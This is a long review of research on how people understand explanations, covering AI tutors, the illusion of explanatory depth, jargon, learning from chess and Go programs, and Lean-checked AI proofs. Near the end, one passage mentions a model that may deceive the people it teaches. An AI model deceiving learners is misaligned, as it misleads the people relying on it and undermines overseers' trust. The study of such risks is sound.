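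Most of the studies in VanLehn's review tested problem solving in science and mathematics. The tutoring programs could not converse freely or improvise new explanations, yet those that gave feedback on each step helped about as much as human tutors did. Much of a tutor's value may therefore come from making students do each step and correcting them immediately, which takes the student's time as well as the tutor's. Someone with an hour to assess an expert's argument can get some of this benefit by questioning the expert, but probably not by listening to a polished talk.

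### AI as the explainer

A language model can rewrite a text for one reader at almost no cost, so a good explanation no longer needs a large audience to be worthwhile. Guidroz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified versions of texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Those who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions. The gain was 14.6 points for biomedical articles and 3.5 for legal texts.

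The benefit was about the same whether or not people could look back at the text, so simplification helped with recall as well as comprehension. Readers also found the simplified texts easier, although people can feel they have understood something when they haven't. The average gain is small, but it required no additional study. Today's models may do better than the one in the trial, but a rewritten page can't give readers much of the background that a specialist acquires over years.

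The questions tested whether readers had understood what a text said, not whether they could tell if it was true. A clear version of a flawed argument might expose the flaw, or it might just be more persuasive, and the trial doesn't show which is more likely.

AI tutors involve more study, and three randomised trials reported in 2026 gave conflicting results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. The stronger students gained most. This is one of the few results that researchers have converted into study time, but the conversion depends on how slowly pupils normally progress.

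In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low found only small gains from Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were similar to those from the exercises alone, and students seldom used the tutor. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues studied 30 instructors at an American university and found that, among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

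These trials differ in the students' ages, the teacher's role and how researchers measured learning, so it is hard to tell why the results conflict. One plausible reason is that some tutors do the thinking that students need to do themselves. Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did far better on practice problems but scored 17% lower on a later exam without help. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm.

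The explanation that gets someone through a problem fastest may therefore leave them with less understanding. None of the three 2026 trials separately measured whether students got better at detecting errors, which someone who must judge an expert's argument would most want to know.

### When help becomes a hindrance

Help that suits a beginner can hold back someone more advanced. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from solving problems, because they lack the knowledge to search for a solution sensibly. Kalyuga and colleagues found in 2001 that trainees did better with worked examples at first, but that this advantage disappeared as they gained experience, and eventually they did better by solving problems.

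Cognitive load theory offers an explanation. A beginner may need to read that friction turns motion into heat before they can understand the next sentence. An advanced student already knows this, but reading it and checking it against what they know still takes some of their limited attention. The extra help may also remove a reason to think. In a 1996 study, McNamara and colleagues gave students different versions of a biology text. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the version that spelled out the connections, while those who knew more did better on inference questions after reading a version with gaps.

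No single explanation is best for everyone, and a reader may outgrow one within a few weeks. Good tutors gradually withdraw help, and a language model could do the same if it had an accurate estimate of what the reader knew. Advanced learners may benefit more from well-chosen examples than from commentary, as some chess grandmasters have from positions selected by a program.

In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more from an AI tutor than weaker ones, though the effect might suggest the opposite. The stronger students may still have been beginners, as even the best in a class can be. They may also have been better at asking questions or reading the answers. Hodds and colleagues found no sign that self-explanation training helped one year group more than another, perhaps because the training gives readers a method and leaves them to supply the explanations.

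### The effect on the comprehension curve

Koedinger's course data allow a rough estimate of how much study time better initial instruction could save. Typical students in the lower half needed about nine more rounds of practice per component than those in the upper half because they started at a lower level. For a subject with a hundred components and three minutes per round, that adds up to 45 extra hours. A better lecture could save all 45 hours if it closed the gap in starting levels, but much of that gap probably reflects earlier knowledge that no one-hour lecture could replace.

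If better teaching made each hour of study as effective as two, 100 hours would yield 63% understanding instead of 39% on the early-gains curve, and about 2% instead of under 1% on the S-shaped curve. Someone who needs 30% understanding would save 35 hours on the first curve and 216 on the second. Better explanation thus saves more time where learning starts slowly, but a listener with only 100 hours would hardly notice the difference there.

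Doubling the speed of learning is also optimistic for most methods researchers have tested. Hake's figures, taken at face value, imply a larger gain, but the students in Chi's experiment learned no more per hour by explaining than by rereading. Text simplification saves readers some effort but adds only a few points to an average score.

Nearly all of these experiments tested learners only once or twice after studying, too few times to tell whether a better explanation changes the shape of the learning curve or only speeds up learning. A better explanation could remove a flat stretch at the start of the curve if learners were stuck because they lacked one idea. Bransford and Johnson's listeners, for example, understood a baffling passage once they knew it was about laundry. If learners lack a hundred ideas, an explainer can put them in a good order and leave out the unnecessary ones, but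 learners still have to acquire the rest.

Expertise reversal implies that detailed help, if it stayed the same throughout, would make understanding rise faster at first and more slowly later. This help would suit a listener who needs 30% of an expert's understanding, but could delay one who needs 90%.

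## Do people know how much they have understood?

A listener who needs 30% of an expert's understanding must be able to tell when they have it, or they won't know when to stop studying. Suppose a listener must judge ten arguments as sound or flawed, understands four of them well enough to be right, and guesses at the other six. On average, seven of the ten verdicts will be correct. A listener who knows which four they understood can rely on those verdicts and send the other six arguments to a specialist. A listener who doesn't know which four they understood can only assume that each verdict has a 30% chance of being wrong. To be safe, they would have to send all ten, so their studying would save no work. A listener who thinks they understood everything sends none and gets three wrong on average.

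Partial understanding is therefore much less useful to people who can't tell it from full understanding or from none. A listener who was more modest in general would no longer trust every one of the ten verdicts, but still wouldn't know which four to keep.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people tend to think they understand how something works better than their own attempts to explain it show. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's method. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items and rated themselves again. They also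 answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

Ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to other researchers' calculations from two of the experiments. They fell less for facts such as capital cities, film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta, so people did not overrate all their knowledge equally.

A fall in ratings doesn't prove that the second rating was right, so tests of what people know are better evidence. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) notes that people who try to explain a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct parts. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people where a bicycle's chain goes. One wrong option had it looped around both wheels, which would make steering impossible. NPR Illinois (2015) reports that over a quarter of people chose wrongly in one of her studies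 and 43% in another. Experienced cyclists did better but still made mistakes. Keil also cites experiments from the 1980s in which students thought they had understood a passage deeply but had often overlooked outright contradictions in it. That error is closer to missing a flaw in an argument.

Later experiments have made the fall in ratings harder to interpret. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked people to rate six items, explain one and then rate all six again. In two of the three experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining an item. The table shows the average fall on a 7-point scale.

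| Experiment | Item they explained | Items they did not explain | People who explained nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (devices) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| 2 (devices) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (devices, nature, politics) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People apparently give a somewhat lower rating when they rate their understanding of the same thing a second time, although comparison groups in earlier experiments usually showed no drop. People who explained how a zipper works also became less sure that they understood snow.

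*The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment* (Wilson and Marsh, 2024) used a method closer to the original. In it, 74 students explained six of twelve household devices. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 4.12 to 3.40 across all twelve, with a larger drop for the devices they had not explained. The quality of a student's explanations was related to how far their ratings fell for the devices they had explained, but not for the others. People therefore seem to learn something about how well they understand a thing by explaining it, but only become more cautious about other things. A listener who wanted to know how well they had understood ten arguments would have to try to explain each one.

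People may also have misread the original question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves work. People who rate their understanding highly may be thinking of how to use the device, and may be right that they know how. Misreading probably doesn't fully explain the fall in ratings, because Meyers and colleagues still found a fall after telling people that understanding meant being able to say how each step causes the next.

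Education doesn't reliably remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor describe a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Perhaps they remembered once understanding the topics from their field and didn't notice how much they had forgotten.

### Confidence after a little learning

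People who know nothing about a subject may judge themselves more accurately than people who have just started to learn it. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) had participants learn to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were only probabilistic signs of a disease. According to Annie Duke's *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, a summary of the research, participants were right 55% of the time at the start and thought they were right 50% of the time.

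After a few cases, beginners' confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this the "beginner's bubble" and attribute it to the error-filled theories that people eagerly formed from very little experience. Later cases conflicted with these theories, and confidence levelled off for a while. But someone who reads a single briefing gets no further cases, and may have to decide while still overconfident.

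The Learning Scientists' *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* (2026) describes a study in which short pieces of information made people more confident and less accurate. If that were common, the comprehension curve would dip below zero at the start. But *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) suggests that an introductory text that presents its subject as complex could make readers aware that they are novices.

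The problem may last well beyond the first few lessons. In *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence*, Lackner and colleagues (2023) analysed four large surveys spanning 30 years. They measured overconfidence by people's tendency to give a wrong answer instead of "I don't know" (*Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence*, 2024). People with intermediate knowledge were the most overconfident and had the most negative attitudes to science, according to *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from LIP, the Portuguese laboratory that led the work. They might also be reluctant to ask a specialist for help, though the surveys don't establish that.

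Guessing could explain part of this result. On true-or-false questions, someone who knows nothing but always guesses gets about half right and half wrong, and so appears to have intermediate knowledge and to be overconfident. Someone who knows equally little but always admits it has no right or wrong answers. A person who gets 90% right can't get more than 10% wrong, so the number of wrong answers has to fall among the most knowledgeable people.

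### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

A related and more famous claim has faced heavy statistical criticism. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves the most. A BMJ column, *When I use a word . . . . Too much healthcare*, lists three objections: small samples, regression to the mean and random noise in people's self-assessments.

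The pattern can arise even if poor performers have no less insight than anyone else. Suppose, as an extreme example, that everyone thinks they did better than 60% of test-takers, whatever their score. The bottom quarter did better than 12.5% on average, so they overestimate themselves by 47.5 points. The top quarter did better than 87.5% on average, so they underestimate themselves by 27.5 points. The best performers know as little about their own standing as the worst, but a chart of these results would suggest that poor performers lack insight. Random errors in scores produce a milder version of this pattern. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) accepts that regression to the mean explains some of the effect and describes the amount as a subject of debate.

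This problem arises when researchers sort people by test score and then compare their confidence with that same score. It therefore matters most for the surveys that Lackner and colleagues analysed, even though they didn't use self-ratings. It hardly affects the beginner's bubble, because that finding is about how the whole group's average confidence and accuracy changed with practice, and random errors mostly cancel out in an average.

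Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, also lists regression to the mean as a possible explanation of the illusion. But random error should raise low ratings about as much as it lowers high ones, so it could lower the average only if researchers had mostly asked people to explain items they had rated highly. The drop in ratings among people who explained nothing is a more serious problem.

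### Explanations that satisfy without explaining

A listener's sense of understanding also depends on how an explanation sounds. In 2008, Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with irrelevant remarks about the brain. Laypeople and even students taking a neuroscience course found the explanations more satisfying with these remarks, especially the bad explanations, but experts did not.

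Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, studied a similar effect in nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was only that crushing candy can produce visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. The complete explanation was that crushing the sugar produces static electricity, whose discharges the candy absorbs and re-emits as visible light.

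| Type of explanation | Change in satisfaction | Change in comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|
| Circular, with jargon added | +0.68 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Circular, with jargon replacing plain words | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Complete, with jargon added | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.55 |
| Complete, with jargon replacing plain words | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Without jargon, circular explanations averaged 2.81 for satisfaction and complete ones averaged 4.40 in a separate experiment. Adding jargon to a circular explanation therefore raised satisfaction by about two-fifths of that difference, although people found the explanation no easier to understand.

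Laypeople could see that the plain circular explanations had gaps, but when the explanations contained jargon, they assumed that it filled the gaps. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also had this effect, so people can't have been learning anything from the terms themselves. This suggests that a little understanding may not be enough to catch bad arguments, because the listeners were able to notice the flaw, but a few unfamiliar words made them less likely to do so.

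Cruz and Lombrozo don't think the reaction is necessarily irrational. Jargon may be a sign that specialists understand the matter, and in several experiments it made people more willing to defer to experts. Deferring is often sensible, but it doesn't help someone whose job is to check the expert.

### When the explanation comes from AI

Language models can write a fluent explanation of almost anything, so people could easily overestimate how much they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 128 people interpreted charts meant to explain AI systems' decisions, with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.44 points among those with at least a master's degree and by 0.30 points among the rest. Trust rose by 0.42 points in the more educated group, more than twice as much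 as in the other. Both ratings were self-reported and could have risen simply because the explanations sounded clear.

Chromik and colleagues tested people's understanding more directly. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt that they understood the system, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. Those explanations were about how a system behaves, and people might judge their understanding more accurately when a language model explains a subject they can check against other sources.

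Felt and measured understanding can also rise together. In the trial by Guidroz and colleagues, readers of the simplified texts found them easier and scored higher on the test. We can't tell whether the feeling rose more than the scores justified, because ease and test scores are on different scales. Asking readers to predict their score before the test would put felt and measured understanding on the same scale.

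People may feel they understand something just because an explanation is available. Wilson describes an experiment by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb in which participants read about invented phenomena. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they learned that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could strengthen this tendency as answers become easier to get. Cruz and Lombrozo also suggest that models may learn to use jargon because people respond well to it, but they did not test this.

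### What corrects the error

Wilson reports that people who reflect carefully on whether they could explain something lower their ratings of their own understanding, but by less than people who write the explanation down. In her own experiments, the correction partly lasted for a week and extended to devices that people had not seen in the first session.

Cruz and Lombrozo found that explaining also weakens the effect of jargon. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying by about 1.1 points, but this fell to 0.5 after people tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. Trying to answer a follow-up question reduced the effect from about 0.95 to 0.55. Both exercises take minutes, so they are among the quickest ways for a listener to find out that an explanation is empty, though neither removed the effect completely.

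In one of these experiments, people also predicted how highly others would rate their explanations. Most of those who had read jargon used none in their own explanations, and their predictions before writing had no reliable relation to the ratings they later received. After they wrote, the correlation between predictions and ratings rose by 0.10. People in every group underestimated the quality of their explanations, though the researchers had expected them to overestimate it. Overconfidence is therefore only part of the problem, because people can underrate their explanations on average and still not know which ones are good.

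Feedback may help people judge how much they have understood. Wilson and Marsh describe a 2019 study by Carpenter and colleagues in which some people were told how closely their confidence matched their results, and others were told only how well they had done. Those who got feedback on their confidence became better at judging their own performance, even on a different kind of task. Someone who regularly assesses experts could practise this way on old arguments whose flaws have since come to light.

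A test with known answers is the most direct check of understanding, but it takes time. Suppose a listener takes a discrimination task with 20 pairs of arguments and picks the sound one in 14 of them, or 70%. About one person in 17 would do at least that well by guessing. With 50 pairs and the same 70% score, about one in 300 would. At three minutes a pair, the longer test takes two and a half hours, which may be more time than the listener had to study the argument.

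## How much have people learned from programs that outperform them?

The best chess and Go programs beat every human player, so their moves can serve as the known answers that a test of understanding needs. Researchers can show people how a program plays and then measure whether their own moves get closer to the program's. The programs give moves without reasons, so in that respect people who learn from them have a harder job than someone who listens to an expert's argument.

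### From AlphaZero's calculations to puzzles

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers and uses them to suggest moves, and the program also searches through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in the network's numbers for ideas that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest players.

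They began with positions where two versions of the program, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. These were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had picked up late in its training. For each position, the search produced a best line of play and some inferior ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the numbers in one layer of the network after t moves of the best line, and z⁻ₜ the numbers after t moves of an inferior line. The researchers looked for a list of weights v such that

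v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The weighted sum is then never lower along the best line, so v may stand for something the plan is meant to increase. If the plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists of weights satisfy the conditions, and a computer picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most weights to zero. Schut and colleagues call this list a concept. Any other position whose best line meets the same conditions is also an example of the concept and can serve as a puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

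Most of these concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some examples of each concept and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. Then they checked whether they could rebuild each remaining concept's vector, v, more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. If they couldn't, the concept was probably not new to people, and they dropped it. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every original thousand.

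After 50 passes through a small set of well-chosen examples, the weaker program did as well on the concept as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of playing itself. Because of the filter, however, the grandmasters saw only ideas that another program had learned from a few examples, so their results are weak evidence of how much of the rest of AlphaZero's play a human could learn.

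### Four grandmasters

All four players hold or have held world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. In the first phase, they solved the puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best continuations, but nobody named or described the concepts. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

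| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's published gain is only six percentage points, which corresponds to 7 out of 16, or 44%.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king. It then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players learn early not to make that trade, but it works here, only because the pawn has moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two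 afterwards.

The whole result depends on the players solving 11 more puzzles in the last phase than in the first. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the two phases at random, so neither set should have been harder on average. If the players had learned nothing, luck would still produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. The players therefore probably did improve, but the cause is less clear. After seeing a dozen surprising answers, a player may simply start to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have shown whether this was the cause. The researchers made this comparison with the weaker program, which learned much less from random positions, but not with people.

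The 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, highlights a concept that one grandmaster failed to learn. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Four puzzles per test are too few to show that some machine concepts are beyond even the best human players. If every concept were equally learnable, and study always raised a player's chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 47%, luck alone would still produce about the same mix of rises, ties and falls.

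These grandmasters also had more relevant background knowledge than almost anyone else. A grandmaster who sees AlphaZero's continuation can often work out why the obvious reply fails, while a club player might see only a list of moves. Schut and colleagues expect other learners to need a different kind of teaching. Even the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles, and one, after seeing the solution, described an idea as hard to spot. The score measures only whether a player found AlphaZero's move, so it also doesn't show whether the player understood the plan or had developed a feel for where such moves occur.

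In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason why strong programs are hard to learn from. In a network that plays at grandmaster level, they could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. People might still learn whatever those deeper layers represent, but a teacher couldn't rely on the usual chess vocabulary to explain it.

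### Go players after AlphaGo

Go players, a much larger group of experts, have had years to learn from programs. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players. Its 37th move in the second game broke a rule that players learn as children, and some people thought the operator had made a mistake. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

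In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. Professionals' moves improved after such programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same situation, and these new moves were associated with better play.

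*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, reports that the quality of moves was fairly stable until 2017, when a free program based on the same kind of technology came out. Move quality rose by just over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The gain seems to have started slowly and then accelerated, as on an S-shaped curve, but an average over many players would have the same shape if some of them had begun using the program later than others.

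The review also describes a natural experiment. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the program, and they did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This is good evidence that the program caused the improvement, but it doesn't show what the players learned from it.

Go players certainly copied some of the programs' moves. Human moves have matched those of a strong program much more often since 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who says that professionals study the corner patterns found by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, and that these have become the norm in top competitions. A player can memorise such patterns because every game starts from an empty board. New moves could also be copied, since a move counts as new if no human had played it before, even if the player first saw it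 on a computer.

Years of studying with Go programs have made professionals better, but they remain far weaker than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has exceeded a rating of 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken literally, those ratings imply that the best human would win about one game in 1,600. Professionals may still understand enough to recognise a good plan when the program shows it to them, but we can't determine that from the records of their games.

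### Imitation or understanding?

A recent experiment separates imitation from understanding more clearly, though on a far simpler task. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,155 people to make ten moves through networks of linked nodes. Each link added or subtracted points, and players could see only the links from their current node. Someone who always took the largest immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points first to reach links worth 400 points each. Following seven of those links brought the total to 2,650.

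Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the players in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half the populations, programs took three of the places in the first generation. Each player in a later generation chose a player from the previous one, watched and repeated that player's solutions to four networks, and then solved new networks alone.

Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, only one discovered the best strategy. In all 15 populations that began with programs, people learned it from them, and in nine of these populations it survived in every later generation, after the programs had gone. The players could not have just repeated the moves they had seen, because every network was new to them. In each generation, about 30–50% also described the strategy in writing when asked how they had approached the task. The others may have used it without being able to put it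 into words, or may not have learned it.

Half of the participants finished the entire study in less than 14 minutes. So the idea was easy to learn, even though almost nobody could find it. It was hard to find because people are reluctant to accept losses, not because it was complex. If much of what machines discover is like this, people could understand a good deal of it with little effort. Some of AlphaZero's plans are similar, because they depend on sacrifices that good players have learned to avoid.

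But Brinkmann and colleagues had to search for a task with this property. In pilot experiments, people discovered the simpler strategies on their own, and strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too complex for them to learn and pass on. Even the strategy in the final experiment tended to fade. Populations that started with programs scored about 405 points more than the all-human ones in the first generation that learned from the programs, but only about 229 more in the last.

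### Ultra-strong machine learning

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three increasingly demanding standards for programs that learn. Weak machine learning means a program gets better with more data. Strong machine learning also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong machine learning requires the program to teach people, so that they do better than they would by studying the same data alone.

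Researchers who apply this standard give two groups the same examples and add the program's explanations for one of them. Both groups then face new cases. The explanatory effect is

E = (average score with explanations) − (average score from examples alone)

A program can qualify only if E is above zero. The grandmaster study lacked this comparison. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first positive result in 2018, with a program that learned rules about relations between things and presented them as short logic programs.

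Explanations can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses. Players take turns occupying cells, and win by holding three cells on one island or three pieces of the same resource. In the test, people saw a position with two highlighted moves and had to pick the better one.

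The program had learned rules for winning in different numbers of moves. You can win in two of your own moves if the first leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third cell is empty. Your opponent can block only one of your pairs, so you complete the other. This rule is short, and you can use it without imagining every reply. The rule for winning in three moves is much harder to use, because you have to find a move that gives you exactly one pair, then check the position after your opponent's reply against the earlier rule.

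Some of the program's explanations led to significantly better play than studying examples alone, and others to significantly worse play. Ai and colleagues account for this with a "cognitive window", which has two limits. An explanation does harm if learning the rule requires searching through more possible rules than working memory can handle. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), an explanation also brings no benefit if applying it takes at least as much mental work as solving the problem with what the learner already knows.

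### Is the cognitive window a threshold?

The limit on learning a rule from a particular explanation behaves like a threshold, much as cognitive load theory would predict. The same rule might help a player who already thinks in pairs but confuse one who doesn't, so a small gain in background knowledge could make a harmful explanation useful.

Understanding of the subject need not have a threshold, because a teacher can divide a rule that is too long, or shorten it by introducing an idea like the pair, and the learner may then improve steadily from one lesson to the next. The 2022 work on sequential teaching took this approach, and its explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard method for sorting a list. The experiments compared only a few explanations. To find out whether the benefit disappears suddenly or shrinks gradually as explanations get longer, researchers would need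 to test many lengths on people whose background knowledge they had measured.

The second limit depends on the task and has little to do with whether the reader has some minimum of knowledge. An explanation that saves no effort is useless to beginners and experts alike, so even an accurate account of how a machine reached its answer may be useless if following it takes as much work as finding the answer.

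Language models have not yet removed these limits. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn a program's rules into plain English and tested the result on 144 people. Participants had to choose the first test for finding one faulty part in an electrical circuit. A good test divides the possible faulty parts evenly. With eight possibilities, a four-four split yields one bit of information, while a one-seven split yields 0.54 bits. The researchers then checked whether participants could apply the idea to a blocked water system and to searching for a number in an ordered list.

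People who read the machine-written explanations did no better on any of the three tasks than people who learned from examples alone. Yet language models used as judges had rated this kind of explanation above the hand-made templates that had helped people in earlier experiments. Their ratings were higher for depth and detail, and apparently no lower for length. Anyone who uses one AI system to check whether another has explained something clearly could also end up favouring explanations that don't help people learn.

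A third group read short explanations of the same strategy written by experts. They did no better overall either. But among the 56 people who had scored higher on the first question, those who read the experts' explanations outperformed the others on circuits by about one standard deviation. This is consistent with people needing a minimum of background knowledge to benefit from an explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers looked at several subgroups after the main analysis had found nothing, this one averaged fewer than 20 people per condition, and a single question is a poor measure of what someone knows.

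### Programs that teach their own concepts

In all of these experiments, the explanation was fixed before the learner saw it. Schut and colleagues suggest grandmasters might learn more if they could play their own move against AlphaZero and see its reply. They also limited the players' time, and think more time might have led to deeper insights.

Kim, Hewitt and three colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposing that language models should teach people what the models have learned through conversation. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study. The model would keep track of what the learner understood and use that to choose the next step. In their imagined example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. It makes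 up a name for a new idea that no human word fits, and designs puzzles that introduce the idea gradually while the player asks questions.

Conversation could widen the cognitive window by letting the program shorten an explanation when it became too much for the learner. Ordinary AI tutors already adapt to pupils, with mixed results, but they teach material that human teachers know and can check. No experiment seems to have tested whether a conversation with a program can teach experts an idea that no human had before.

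Kim and colleagues also expect such a test to be difficult. Every conversation is different, so researchers would struggle to repeat an experiment or identify which part of it had helped, and a human examiner may be unable to judge ideas beyond human knowledge. Chess avoids this last problem, because a player who has learned something should find better moves. The proposal also depends on a cooperative teacher. Kim and colleagues advise against relying on it in high-stakes cases where the model may be deceptive, and recommend examining its internal workings instead.

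## How quickly have mathematicians understood proofs found by AI?

Unlike AlphaZero's chess moves, a mathematical proof comes with reasons. In 2026 AI systems proved several famous results, and mathematicians have had to learn arguments that no person had fully worked out. The release dates are public, so we can see roughly how soon specialists could explain each proof. But nobody has tested their understanding or counted their hours of study, so we have to rely on what they wrote and said about the proofs, which is weaker evidence than a test.

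### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, states that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and gives the rule that justifies each step. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by the permitted rules. It checks a proof of several million lines the same way, so a proof can be verified without anyone understanding why it works.

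On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day by answering four questions:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, and experts had already vetted it.
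2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent programs compared them and found no difference.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. For two of these checkers, a separate formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, shows that they can never let an invalid argument through.

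Only the first question requires a person to understand any mathematics, and the text they need to understand is short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains what each clause in the statements of the release's main theorems rules out. For instance, the Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, but a correct statement of it must exclude the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without that exclusion, the statement would be false, and no proof checker could detect that it was the wrong statement.

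A successful check also guarantees nothing about a written proof published with the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, did not correspond to the written one. Someone studying the written proof would have learned a different argument from the one Lean's kernel had accepted.

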